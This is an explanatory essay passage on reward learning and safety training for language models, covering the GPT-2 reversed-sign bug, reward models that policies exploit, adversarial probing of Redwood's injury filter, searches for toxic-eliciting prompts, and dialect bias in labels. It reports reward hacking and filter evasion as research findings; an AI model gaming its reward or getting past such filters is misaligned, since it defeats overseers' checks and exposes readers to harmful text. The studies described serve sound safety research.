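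The same researchers found that a small software difference can disrupt a training run. Two standard libraries handle a tiny constant differently in Adam, the algorithm that updates the network's weights. With one library's version, Adam changed the weights of a larger GPT-2 too aggressively early in training. One happiness run reached 17.5 nats from the reference model, when the target was 6.

### A simulated labeller

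The true reward behind human preferences is unknown, so Ziegler and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew it. They used the review classifier's score as the true reward and replaced the human labeller with a program that always chose the continuation with the higher score. They could then measure how much of the true reward a policy gained when it learned only from these choices.

With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices, the policy did nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores. That is many more than the 5,000 human choices that were enough for the style tasks, even though the simulated labeller never made a mistake. But the simulation measured how many choices it takes to recover nearly all of a known reward, while the human comparisons measured when further labels stop changing which continuation people prefer. The simulation also used a smaller GPT-2,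 with 124 million parameters.

The team then plotted the classifier's average score against the policy's distance from the reference model. The score rose with distance, and the writing became less natural. A simple case shows what shape to expect. Suppose that the reference model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(r/β), which moves the whole bell curve up by 1/β without changing its width. Its distance from the reference model is then 1/(2β²) nats, so

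rise in average score = √(2 × distance)

At a distance of 2 nats, the average score can rise by 2 standard deviations. Doubling that gain in style requires four times the distance, so a rise of 4 standard deviations takes 8 nats.

The best achievable curve flattens for any reward, including for real scores, which do not follow a bell curve exactly. Its slope at each point equals β, which developers have to lower to let the policy move further. Each additional step away from ordinary prose therefore adds less style per nat, while the text keeps getting stranger.

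The plot's horizontal axis shows KL divergence, which doesn't measure how natural the text seems to readers. Policies trained without a KL penalty write gibberish, so the text must stop seeming natural at some level of divergence. But Ziegler and colleagues did not ask people to rate naturalness at each level, so a developer can't tell from the curve where readers would begin to object.

### The flipped sign

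During the happiness experiments, a code change at OpenAI introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy began to train toward text that labellers would rate lowest. Reversing the reward alone usually produces incoherent text, which is easy to recognise as a failure, but with both signs reversed the text stayed fluent.

Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy quickly learned to write only such text, even when given an innocent passage. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

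It may seem odd that reversing both terms kept the text readable, since a reversed penalty ought to reward straying from the reference model. OpenAI has not published the faulty code. Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script about the accident, offers a plausible reconstruction in which one mistake took effect in two places. The intended reward was

r − β log(π/ρ)

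First the mistake reversed the penalty, giving r + β log(π/ρ). Then it reversed the total:

−[r + β log(π/ρ)] = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The penalty had changed sign twice, so it was correct, but the human part of the reward had changed sign only once. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(−r/β), which keeps the English fluent but makes the continuations people disliked most more likely.

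The police-station example could include a fourth continuation, in which the constable uses a slur and hits a visitor. If the reference model writes it once in a thousand times and the reward model scores it at −8, correct training with β = 1 would make it rarer than one in three million. With the sign reversed, it would make up about 61% of the policy's output.

To steer a policy away from explicit text, the reward model has to recognise it and score it far below everything else. Reversing the sign of those scores makes explicit text score highest. The team's instructions ranked offensive text below sad text, so the bug rewarded offensive text most. If the instructions had mentioned only happiness, the bug would presumably have produced gloomy stories.

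GPT-2 could already write such text from its earlier training, and the labels only made that text easy to single out. The reference model may also explain why the policy settled on sexual content rather than another kind of offensive text, since the instructions had ruled out every kind. Among texts with equally low scores, the formula favours those to which the reference model already assigned a higher probability.

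Yudkowsky (2017) had described the general danger two years earlier in *Hyperexistential separation*. If a system contains an exact representation of what people value, a small change is enough to make it pursue the opposite. He concluded that designers should keep advanced systems well separated from any design whose outcome would be worse than extinction.

Participants in a forum discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, disagreed about how much the GPT-2 accident adds to this worry. One had reversed an objective by mistake many times, and the system usually learned nothing. This participant thought people would notice and switch the system off. The participant conceded that the bug would be more plausible in a system that already knew a great deal before anyone gave it a goal, but doubted that advanced systems would be built that way.

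GPT-2 was closer to that second case, because it could already write fluently before the reward was attached, and the reversed reward redirected that ability. But the accident did no lasting damage, and "maximally bad" meant lowest on one set of labelling instructions, which is far from the worst text a language model could write.

Ziegler and colleagues suggested that labellers should be able to halt training if they suddenly see nothing but explicit text. They modelled this on the Andon cord, which any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. This would work for errors that are obvious to anyone who reads the output. It would help much less when the reward is only slightly wrong, because each continuation would look acceptable.

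### One judge's taste in poems and tunes

OpenAI released code for training a small GPT-2 on offline comparisons, and the independent writer Gwern Branwen used it to train GPT-2 on his own judgements. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning*, he explains that prediction alone had disappointed him because training a network to predict a large collection of poetry, some great and some terrible, does not push it to learn which is which. He hoped his choices would teach it the difference.

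Branwen set the goal, labelled the examples and judged the result himself, so unlike in the 2019 study, no contractor had to guess what he wanted. He tried poetry first but soon switched to music in ABC notation, which writes melodies as ordinary text. Over about 23 rounds, he generated tunes, chose between them in pairs and trained again, ending with 7,429 comparisons.

During training, the model repeatedly collapsed into writing tunes that looped the same few notes or phrases. The better versions seemed to the experimenter to have less of the repetition that spoils machine-written music. But when he compared tunes from the tuned and original models blind, the tuned model won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%.

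With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 51%. The training may have made the tunes slightly worse or had no effect, but the results rule out an improvement like the one in the style tasks. Branwen was also grading a model trained on his own taste, which should have favoured the model.

He considered several explanations, including poor training settings and the lack of a shared opening for the tunes in each pair. He mainly suspected that he had too few ratings, since summarisation had needed up to 60,000. The reward model predicted his choices poorly, and the policy easily found tunes that the reward model overrated.

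Branwen's comparisons held less information than the 5,000 behind the style results, although there were more of them. Each of those 5,000 picked the best of four continuations and so showed that one beat three others. Together they contain 15,000 pairwise results, about twice as many as Branwen had. His labels also had to cover whole tunes instead of continuations of at most 24 tokens. When a tune of several hundred tokens loses a comparison, the result gives little indication of which bar was at fault.

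Branwen proposed two changes. The first was to estimate a rank for every tune from all the comparisons together and train the reward model on those ranks. This would get more out of the comparisons, because each one would also inform the scores of tunes outside the pair compared. The second was to drop the policy and improve the text directly, by calculating which small changes would raise the reward model's score and making them. This might save computation, but it would not by itself fix a reward model that overrates bad tunes, because a direct search can find those tunes too.

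Sentiment may have been unusually easy to teach. GPT-2 had read many happy and unhappy sentences before anyone labelled one, but its training may have included nothing that corresponded to what Branwen likes in a melody. Expert judgement is often more like his taste in melodies than like sentiment, so the 5,000 comparisons that were enough in 2019 are a poor guide to how many an expert would need to provide.

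## Does the method make continuations safer?

The 2019 style experiments addressed safety only through an instruction to mark down offensive text. Later researchers targeted safety directly. Some trained a pretrained language model on a judge's ratings, some used the judge to reject unsafe text after the model had generated it, and others used the judge during pretraining. The targeted kind of text became rarer in almost all of these experiments. However, each team defined unsafe text differently, and all of them counted unsafe outputs rather than measuring harm to readers.

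### Training on a yes-or-no verdict

In *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) aimed to make GPT-2 write fewer story continuations in which characters break social norms, by anything from rudeness to murder. The experiment was an early use of the method and used a version of GPT-2 with only 117 million parameters.

The labels came mainly from *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic. Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well, so each sentence could be labelled by the character it describes. Earlier researchers had used the comic to train a classifier that marks sentences as normative or non-normative. Peng and colleagues adapted this classifier to science-fiction summaries and to *Plotto*, a catalogue of plots for popular fiction. The classifier worked poorly on a set of short stories about everyday life, so they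 collected new labels for those.

During training, GPT-2 writes a one-sentence continuation and the classifier gives a verdict C, which is 1 for an acceptable sentence and 0 for an unacceptable one. If L is the ordinary prediction loss, averaged over the words of the sentence, the training loss is

L × [1 + s(1 − C)]

where s is the strength of the punishment, which shrinks as training goes on. An accepted sentence keeps its ordinary loss L, and a rejected one gets L × (1 + s). With s = 0.8, a loss of 2 becomes 3.6. Murder and rudeness get the same multiplier, because the verdict has no degrees.

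Reducing the loss on a sentence's own words makes that sentence more likely, so a larger multiplier on that loss would reinforce the text that the classifier rejected. The scheme makes sense if the target words come from elsewhere, such as the story's real next sentence, because a rejection would then train the model more strongly toward the original story. Peng and colleagues call the targets "ground truth" but don't explain where they come from. The results suggest that training did move the model in the intended direction.

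To measure the effect, the researchers asked 70 crowd workers to label continuations from before and after this training, with at least three labels per sentence.

| Stories | Non-normative before | Non-normative after | Sentences per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 58% | 23% | about 50 |
| *Plotto* | 73% | 53% | about 50 |
| Science fiction | 27% | 18% | about 300 |

The drop for everyday stories is too large to be due to chance. The drop for *Plotto* is close to the smallest that a test on 50 sentences could distinguish from chance. People made these judgements, so the result doesn't depend on the classifier scoring a model it helped train. The text also stayed about as predictable as before, which suggests that it stayed fluent.

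The drop was in non-normative text, which includes both violence and bad manners. One sentence classed as non-normative describes a man who feels morally superior to his family because he is rich. The classifier also labels each sentence without its context, so it can't detect whether the story condemns what a character does. Its standard of good behaviour reflects mainstream American culture, as the researchers acknowledge.

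They also compared the classifier's labels with those from a standard list of positive and negative words, and the two disagreed on 47% of sentences. Errors in the word list probably explain some of the disagreement, but rewarding positive sentiment seems to be a poor substitute for rewarding decent behaviour.

The same training worked less well on toxic language. After GPT-2 had learned from an even mix of toxic and harmless comments, crowd workers found 33% of its continuations toxic, and punishment reduced this only to 29%. When the prompt was the single word "black", punishment reduced the toxic share from 70% to 50%.

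### Rejecting continuations in which someone gets hurt

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a filter for stories at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Given three sentences of a story, their system had to write a fourth in which nobody gets injured. The ban on injuries was arbitrary, but the team wanted a task on which ordinary contractors could recognise failures, so that it could aim for a far lower failure rate than researchers usually try to measure.

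They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on fan fiction. Contractors labelled each of its continuations individually, rather than comparing it with others, as injurious, not injurious or unsure. A continuation was injurious if it described or implied a new physical injury to a person or animal, or made an existing injury worse. They trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled continuations, about a tenth of them injurious, and counted "unsure" as injurious.

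The system then used rejection sampling with a threshold so strict that the classifier rejected a third of continuations, an average of 1.5 draws for each sentence a reader sees, but quality hardly fell. Redwood Research's first post on the project gives a rejection rate of over half but also reports little loss of quality, with raters preferring the unfiltered text about 51% of the time (50% would mean no difference). These results are averages, though. Only about one in forty continuations contained an injury before filtering, and quality would presumably fall more in a battle scene than in a picnic scene.

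Contractors found injuries in 2.4% of a test set of 100,033 continuations, or roughly 2,400. Two of these got past the filter, about 0.003% of the continuations it accepted. Because this estimate rests on only two failures, the true rate could be several times higher, but it is certainly far below 2.4%.

The researchers then paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, and trained it on those examples. Afterwards, people needed about twice as long to find a failure, but determined people still found some. On ordinary stories, the estimated failure rate went from 0.003% to 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error.

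Within months, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* called the tone of the first post too positive. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. They still found failures, some of them blatant, both in random samples and in deliberate searches. They suspect that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the examples written to fool it, and they think it was too small to understand every description of an injury.

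Almost all of the improvement on ordinary stories came from contractors' labels and a strict threshold, before the adversarial work. This is good evidence that non-expert judgement can make a filter reliable when the rule is simple and nobody is trying to get round it. We can infer little from it about how the filter would perform against a user who keeps trying to get violent text.

Redwood also considered training the story model against the classifier. It concluded that this would mainly save the computation spent on rejected drafts. It suggested using reinforcement learning to make failures rare and the classifier to catch the rest, but did not build this combined system.

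### Tagging harmful text during pretraining

Training after pretraining has to suppress text that the model has already learned to write. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried using human preferences from the start of pretraining instead. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens, which is a tiny scale by current standards.

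In the method that worked best, a toxicity classifier scored every sentence of the training data, and software put a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence depending on whether its score passed a threshold. The model then learned to predict the tagged text in the ordinary way. To generate text, the researchers started the model off with the "good" tag. The model still learned what threats and insults look like, but as text that follows a "bad" tag.

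The average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011, about a thirteenfold drop. The score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, and the same classifier supplied the tags used in training. Any kind of abuse it misses would therefore be treated as non-toxic in both training and the final test. Peng and colleagues found a much smaller effect on toxicity when they asked people to judge it.

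Deleting low-scoring documents also worked, but on two other tasks, avoiding personal data and following a style guide for Python code, it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method. Tagging preserved most of that ability. Neither method made the model safe against an adversary. When another language model searched for prompts that drew out toxic text, the tagged model stayed up to ten times less toxic than an ordinary one, but its toxicity scores kept rising through all ten rounds of the search.

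For comparison, the researchers took ordinary models that were half or nine tenths of the way through pretraining and used tags only for the rest. Both ended up with worse toxicity scores than the model that had seen tags throughout. Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning desirable behaviour from the start is better than learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. But these two models also saw tags on only half or a tenth as much text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback's timing from the effect of its amount. It also leaves out the method of the 2019 study, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which the team tried but dropped because the results were not competitive.

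Later work has separated these questions a little. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. Language models rather than people rated how harmful each document was. The researchers rewrote harmful documents so that they explained the harm, turned the worst ones into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. During generation, the software discarded the half of the candidate continuations after which the model gave the tag the highest probability.

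After ordinary safety training, models with and without these changes looked about equally safe. They differed in how often they complied with harmful requests after the researchers trained them further on mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
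| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |
| With warning tags as well | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful text from the training data made the model slightly less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen such text does not learn how to respond to it. When they added the warning tags only after pretraining, about 30% of the harmful requests succeeded. Safety seems to wear off more easily when developers add it late, at least in models of this size.

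Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested timing directly. Using the same data, they introduced the interventions at the start of pretraining, after 20%, after 60%, or never, and trained only on safe text before the interventions began. Under ordinary sampling, the models were often safest when the interventions began after 20% or 60%. When the software used the warning tags to steer generation, starting immediately worked best. Models with later starts were also trained on less of the safety data, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount of that data, so timing itself appears to matter.

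Developers normally apply preferences after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gave several models the same later training, which included 270,000 preference pairs for DPO. Models whose pretraining data included favourable descriptions of AI behaviour were still better aligned afterwards than the others.

### A language model in the labeller's place

The recent work closest to the original continuation task is Meta's *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026). A 1.4-billion-parameter model received the openings of web documents, many of them chosen because they were unsafe, and wrote sixteen 128-token continuations of each. A judge scored these along with the document's real next passage, and DPO trained the model on the best and the worst. This is the familiar loop of sampling, choosing and training, but it runs during pretraining, and the judge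 is a language model trained on labels from another language model.

The model's safety score, a weighted average over five sets of test prompts, rose from 76.9 to 91.1 when the researchers continued the pretraining of an existing model, and from 85.2 to 97.5 when they pretrained from scratch. A larger language model did the final scoring, which is a better check than reusing the training judge. But both judges were given the same short question, whether the text is safe, without the passage that came before the text. The comic-strip classifier of 2020 also rated text without the preceding context.

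When a model was trained from scratch, choosing between continuations added little to safety. The researchers also had a language model rewrite unsafe passages, and trained a model from scratch only to imitate the rewrites. That model scored 96.7 for safety, compared with 97.5 for the model trained with a judge. The judge mainly improved the quality of the writing. The model trained with it beat a standard reference model's continuations of ordinary passages 32% of the time, compared with under 2% for the model that only imitated rewrites. In continued pretraining, choosing between continuations mattered more for safety, since imitating rewrites reached only about 85.

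One failed run shows why the two measures belong together. A model trained on its own continuations without any judge, and its output collapsed into strings of words and symbols that were all safe but meaningless.

### What safety labels cost speakers of a dialect

All these methods depend on someone's judgment of what is toxic, and researchers have traced one error in that judgment from the labels to the text a model writes.

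Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that crowd workers rating tweets for toxicity were more likely to label them "offensive" if they were in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans though not confined to them. In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, the correlation between the dialect and that label was 0.42. Classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect.

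When researchers told labellers which dialect a tweet was in, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive, which shows a bias rather than noise in their labels. This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation that the labellers were wrong, because the words stayed the same, whereas the tweets behind a correlation might have differed in content.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in the language model itself. They made GPT-2 less toxic in four ways, including further training on harmless comments and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations. All four relied on the same collection of labelled online comments. The researchers then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

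One of the methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity also rose more on harmless tweets in African American English than on their equivalents in White-aligned English, so a difference in topic can't explain the gap. The untreated GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At full strength, another of the methods raised that ratio to almost 400.

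Crowd workers compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, half of them in each dialect. They rated all the treated models less toxic than the original, but found that the treated models' continuations were less relevant, less fluent and a poorer match for the tweet's style when the tweet was in African American English. A story model with this fault could write the constable at the police counter well enough, but it would stray from the topic whenever a visitor spoke in that dialect.

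Xu and colleagues trace the damage to two features of the comments. Labellers who didn't know the dialect mistook it for abuse, and much real abuse is aimed at minorities, so a classifier learns to associate mentions of minorities with toxicity. Better-informed labellers would help only with the first problem, because the labels on the real abuse are already correct.

Korbak and colleagues cite this study and another from the same year, by Welbl and colleagues, as evidence that removing text from the training data can amplify social biases. But their own tags came from a classifier trained on the same family of labelled comments, though in a version meant to reduce unintended bias. We can't tell from an average toxicity score whether the model's thirteenfold improvement also came with amplified social biases.

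More recent work has found the same bias in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) gave reward models matched texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, their term for the dialect. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was 4% lower on average for the dialect texts, and they often scored these texts below the mainstream versions. This effect is smaller than the one in the 2019 classifiers, although the two measures are not directly comparable. Mire and colleagues tested the reward models rather than policies trained on them, so the evidence that such a bias damages a model's writing still comes mainly from GPT-2.

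### Clinicians as judges

Contractors can tell whether a character in a story has been injured, but it is much harder to tell whether a reply will help or endanger someone who is losing touch with reality. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes how OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians on such replies. They wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of replies and advised on what a good reply should do. The conversations concerned psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

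Clinicians then reviewed more than 1,800 replies from different models. Depending on the topic, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another about whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between two models rather than create one, so the improvement is probably real. Their disagreements also raise the question of whose judgement a reward should follow.

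It is harder to say how much of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 came from the clinicians' advice, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same model trained on ordinary labellers' judgements. Clinicians from the same network also helped to define good replies and then judged the results, much as the labellers in 2019 graded policies trained on their own choices.

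OpenAI also estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common in actual use. It did not report what happened to the people who received the replies, so we can only infer that fewer of them came to harm. That inference is plausible where a reply had encouraged a delusion or a suicide plan, but weaker where clinicians disagreed about which reply was better.

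## Do experts give a better reward than ordinary labellers?

The argument for paying clinicians or other experts is that a reward model is limited by what its labellers can tell apart. Suppose two replies recommend different doses of a drug, one safe and one dangerous, and the labellers can't tell which is which. They pick each reply about half the time, so training gives the two about the same score. More labels from the same people would only bring the scores closer together. A pharmacist could separate them with a handful of choices.

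How much this matters depends on how often ordinary labellers miss such distinctions and whether the text's readers care about them.

### Labels closer to what the researchers wanted

When the expert is the researcher who set the task, a good labeller makes the same choices as the researcher. In Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 study, the hired labellers did this poorly, and worse on summaries than on happy continuations. According to the paper's appendix, two authors picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and an author and a labeller 38%.

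Labellers agreed with each other more often than with the authors on summaries, but less often on happy continuations. The difference could be chance, but labellers who shared a shortcut would produce the same pattern. The policy trained on their labels did learn to copy, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. The labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts.

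A year later, Stiennon and colleagues tried to close the gap by working closely with their labellers. During paid training, labellers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, then stayed in touch through a shared chat room, office hours and video calls. Before seeing the original post or comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. They were paid by the hour rather than per comparison, so they had less reason to hurry.

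The 2020 labellers chose between two summaries, so random picks would agree half the time instead of a quarter. The table therefore also gives a rescaled figure, (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for random picks and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Two researchers | Researcher and labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, 2019 | 62% (0.49) | 44% (0.25) |
| Summaries, 2019 | 61% (0.48) | 38% (0.17) |
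| Summaries, 2020 | 73% (0.46) | 77% (0.54) |

The researchers were no more consistent in 2020 than in 2019, but the labellers had caught up with them. The 77% figure comes from one subset of the data. The estimate for all the training comparisons is 73%, which still matches the researchers' agreement with one another.

A simple model fits these numbers well. In it, each comparison has a right answer, researchers find it 84% of the time and labellers 82%, and everyone errs independently. Two researchers would then agree 73% of the time, two labellers 70%, and a researcher and the majority of three labellers 78%. The measured rates were 73%, 72% and 77%. The remaining errors therefore look mostly like noise, which extra labels can average out. But the "right answer" here is only whatever researchers and labellers have in common, so a bias they share wouldn't show up in the fit.

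Screening and training seem to work on other tasks too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the screened labellers behind InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If an expert is someone who knows what the researcher wants, an ordinary labeller can apparently become one with enough instruction. But such instruction can't teach the judgement of a psychiatrist or a novelist, so the claim that professionals give a better reward needs separate evidence.

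### A reward from writers' corrections

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), which trained reward models on an existing collection of 1,282 paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited, with about eight edits per paragraph. The edits removed clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation. Each paragraph also had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

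An edit gives a preference if we assume that the writer prefers the edited version to the draft. In an ordinary comparison, a labeller may have to choose between two bad paragraphs that differ in dozens of ways. Edits avoid this problem because the two versions differ only where the writer saw something to fix.

The researchers used 1,000 of the pairs for training. Each pair gave four training examples. Two showed both versions, once in each order, with the edited version as the answer, and the other two each showed one version with its score. The best model was ModernBERT, a small text-reading network, which beat a much larger language model trained on the same edits.

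They tested it on 4,729 judgements from five collections. The table compares its accuracy with that of Skywork, a leading general-purpose reward model, and Pangram, a program that only detects machine-written text.

| Texts compared | Judges | Pairs | Reward from edits | General reward | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and machine | Experts | 1,120 | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Long stories, human or machine | Experts | 144 | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
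| Machine drafts and edited versions | Experts | 1,206 | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers | Experts | 300 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Two machine texts | Crowd | 1,959 | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

General-purpose language models did even worse when asked to judge without examples. GPT-4o averaged 41% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 averaged 52%, mainly because they preferred machine prose to human prose. One model ranked its own paragraph above a passage by the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Annie Ernaux.

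The 74% average gives each collection equal weight, and it falls to 70% if every judgement counts equally. The near-perfect result in the first row is weak evidence of taste, because a program that only detects machine text does just as well. The result on the edited drafts is better evidence, because the detector is close to chance there. On pairs by two human writers, the reward learned from edits did no better than GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt.

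The edit-based reward beat the general one on all four collections judged by experts but lost on the one judged by ordinary users, where its performance was indistinguishable from chance. Length may explain part of the loss, because the edit-based reward was trained on short paragraphs and many of the texts judged by ordinary users were long. However, it did well on long stories, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The simplest explanation is that the model learned what these experts like and that ordinary users have different preferences.

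To test whether the reward was useful, Chakrabarty and colleagues had language models write 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. An editing model proposed 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model scored them. Nine experienced writers then ranked three versions from best to worst: the first draft, the top-scoring revision and a revision picked at random from those that scored at least as well as the draft. The average rank was 1.58 for the top-scoring revision, 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward model's choice of revision rather than from revision itself.

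The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% of the time when the two scores were more than one point apart. When the gap was half a point or less, a single writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time. Larger score differences therefore predict the writers' preferences somewhat better, but small ones barely predict them at all.

This reward was used only to rank drafts, not to train a policy. Choosing the best of 20 drafts moves the output at most about 2 nats from the editing model's usual output, whereas training moved the 2019 happiness policy 10 nats. So the 66% agreement on revised drafts doesn't show how well a policy would write after training that far on the writers' reward.

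It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the writers' expertise. The general reward model had different training data and a different purpose, so the comparison mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of training a model to judge prose. Training a second reward model on ordinary readers' edits of the same paragraphs would have separated the two.

### Judging taste once the mistakes are gone

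Standard reward models may do badly on prose because they learn mostly to spot mistakes from their labels. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Correctness* with a benchmark called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote poems, stories, advertisements and other pieces in English and Chinese, and the researchers discarded texts that had bad grammar or factual errors or that clearly departed from the request. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point, which left 1,800 pairs.

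Four standard reward models, which output a single score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Reward models of this kind reach about 95% on a common benchmark of safety, accuracy and instruction-following. Fourteen general language models used as judges averaged 53.9%.

Some details weaken the result. One of the four reward models was built to judge mathematics, and another model's published English results are identical to the mathematics model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without those figures, the average is still only about 55%. The researchers also describe the pairs as matched for length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. That difference should have helped any reward model that favours long answers, which makes the poor scores more surprising.

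Three generative reward models, which write out an analysis before choosing, did better, averaging about 65% across the two languages. The best reached 81.8% in English, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%, so writing an analysis first doesn't guarantee good choices.

The form of the reward model may therefore matter as much as who supplies its labels. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test because its labels came from professional screenwriters. As in the original task, more or less, a model continues a story, here given the characters, the plot so far and an outline. The screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs but did not explain their choices.

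The team asked another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and to give reasons. They kept its reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, which left about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, where random verdicts would have left a quarter. They first trained a generative reward model to imitate this reasoning. They then trained it on the remaining screenwriters' pairs and on extra pairs where several language models agreed, giving it a reward for each correct verdict.

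On 500 new pairs, the model matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini and 62% for Claude 4 Sonnet. A standard reward model of the same size, trained on preference data from the same sources, matched them 54.1% of the time, about what we would expect from *Beyond Correctness*. Training on experts' choices therefore doesn't guarantee a reward that matches their preferences. The success of the small model trained on writers' edits suggests that a single score can work when the labels show more precisely what the expert objected to.

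Li and colleagues then trained a policy with their reward. For each story, they sampled several continuations and picked one at random as a baseline. Each of the others received +1 if the reward model ranked it above the baseline and −1 if not. On 300 new prompts, human judges preferred the trained policy's continuations 72% of the time and those of the same model before this training 18% of the time, with the rest tied. Judges also preferred the trained policy's continuations in 63% of comparisons with a policy trained the same way on the standard reward.

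A reward built partly on expert choices can therefore improve a story-writing model as well as rank its drafts. But the experiment varied the design of the reward model and never replaced the screenwriters with ordinary labellers. Some of the training labels also came from language models, so the policy didn't learn only from the screenwriters' preferences. The team acknowledges that the reward reflects its particular annotators' preferences.

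### When readers disagree with writers

The crowd judgements in the writing benchmark suggested that experts and the public may want different things. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested this directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* by showing both groups the same passages. The experts were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers also hire ordinary labellers.

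The 28 writers and several language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors. Readers saw one human and one machine passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. No writer judged their own work. In one condition, the language models were given only a prompt with instructions and sample passages. In the other, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

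The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and a value below 1 means a preference for the human passage. The percentages, calculated from the ratios, are how often each group chose the machine's passage.

| Machine text | Judged on | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted | Match to author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
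| Trained on the author's books | Quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Trained on the author's books | Match to author's style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The trained writers judged the quality of prompted text unfavorably and the general readers judged it favorably, so reward models trained on the two groups' judgments would push a policy in opposite directions on this kind of prose.

The trained writers seem to notice something that general readers miss or don't mind. The more confidently an AI detector flagged a passage, the less often the writers chose it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers did not penalise detectable machine text. The writers also agreed with one another far more. On the quality of prompted text, their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.08 for general readers. One writer's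 label therefore predicts other writers' choices much better than one general reader's label predicts other general readers' choices, although writers also disagree among themselves.

Skill may not fully explain the difference. The 28 judges also wrote the human passages. They never saw their own, but they were comparing machine text with the work of people who had similar training and may have shared their style. General readers may also prefer familiar text, which is a bias if the labels are meant to record originality rather than enjoyment.

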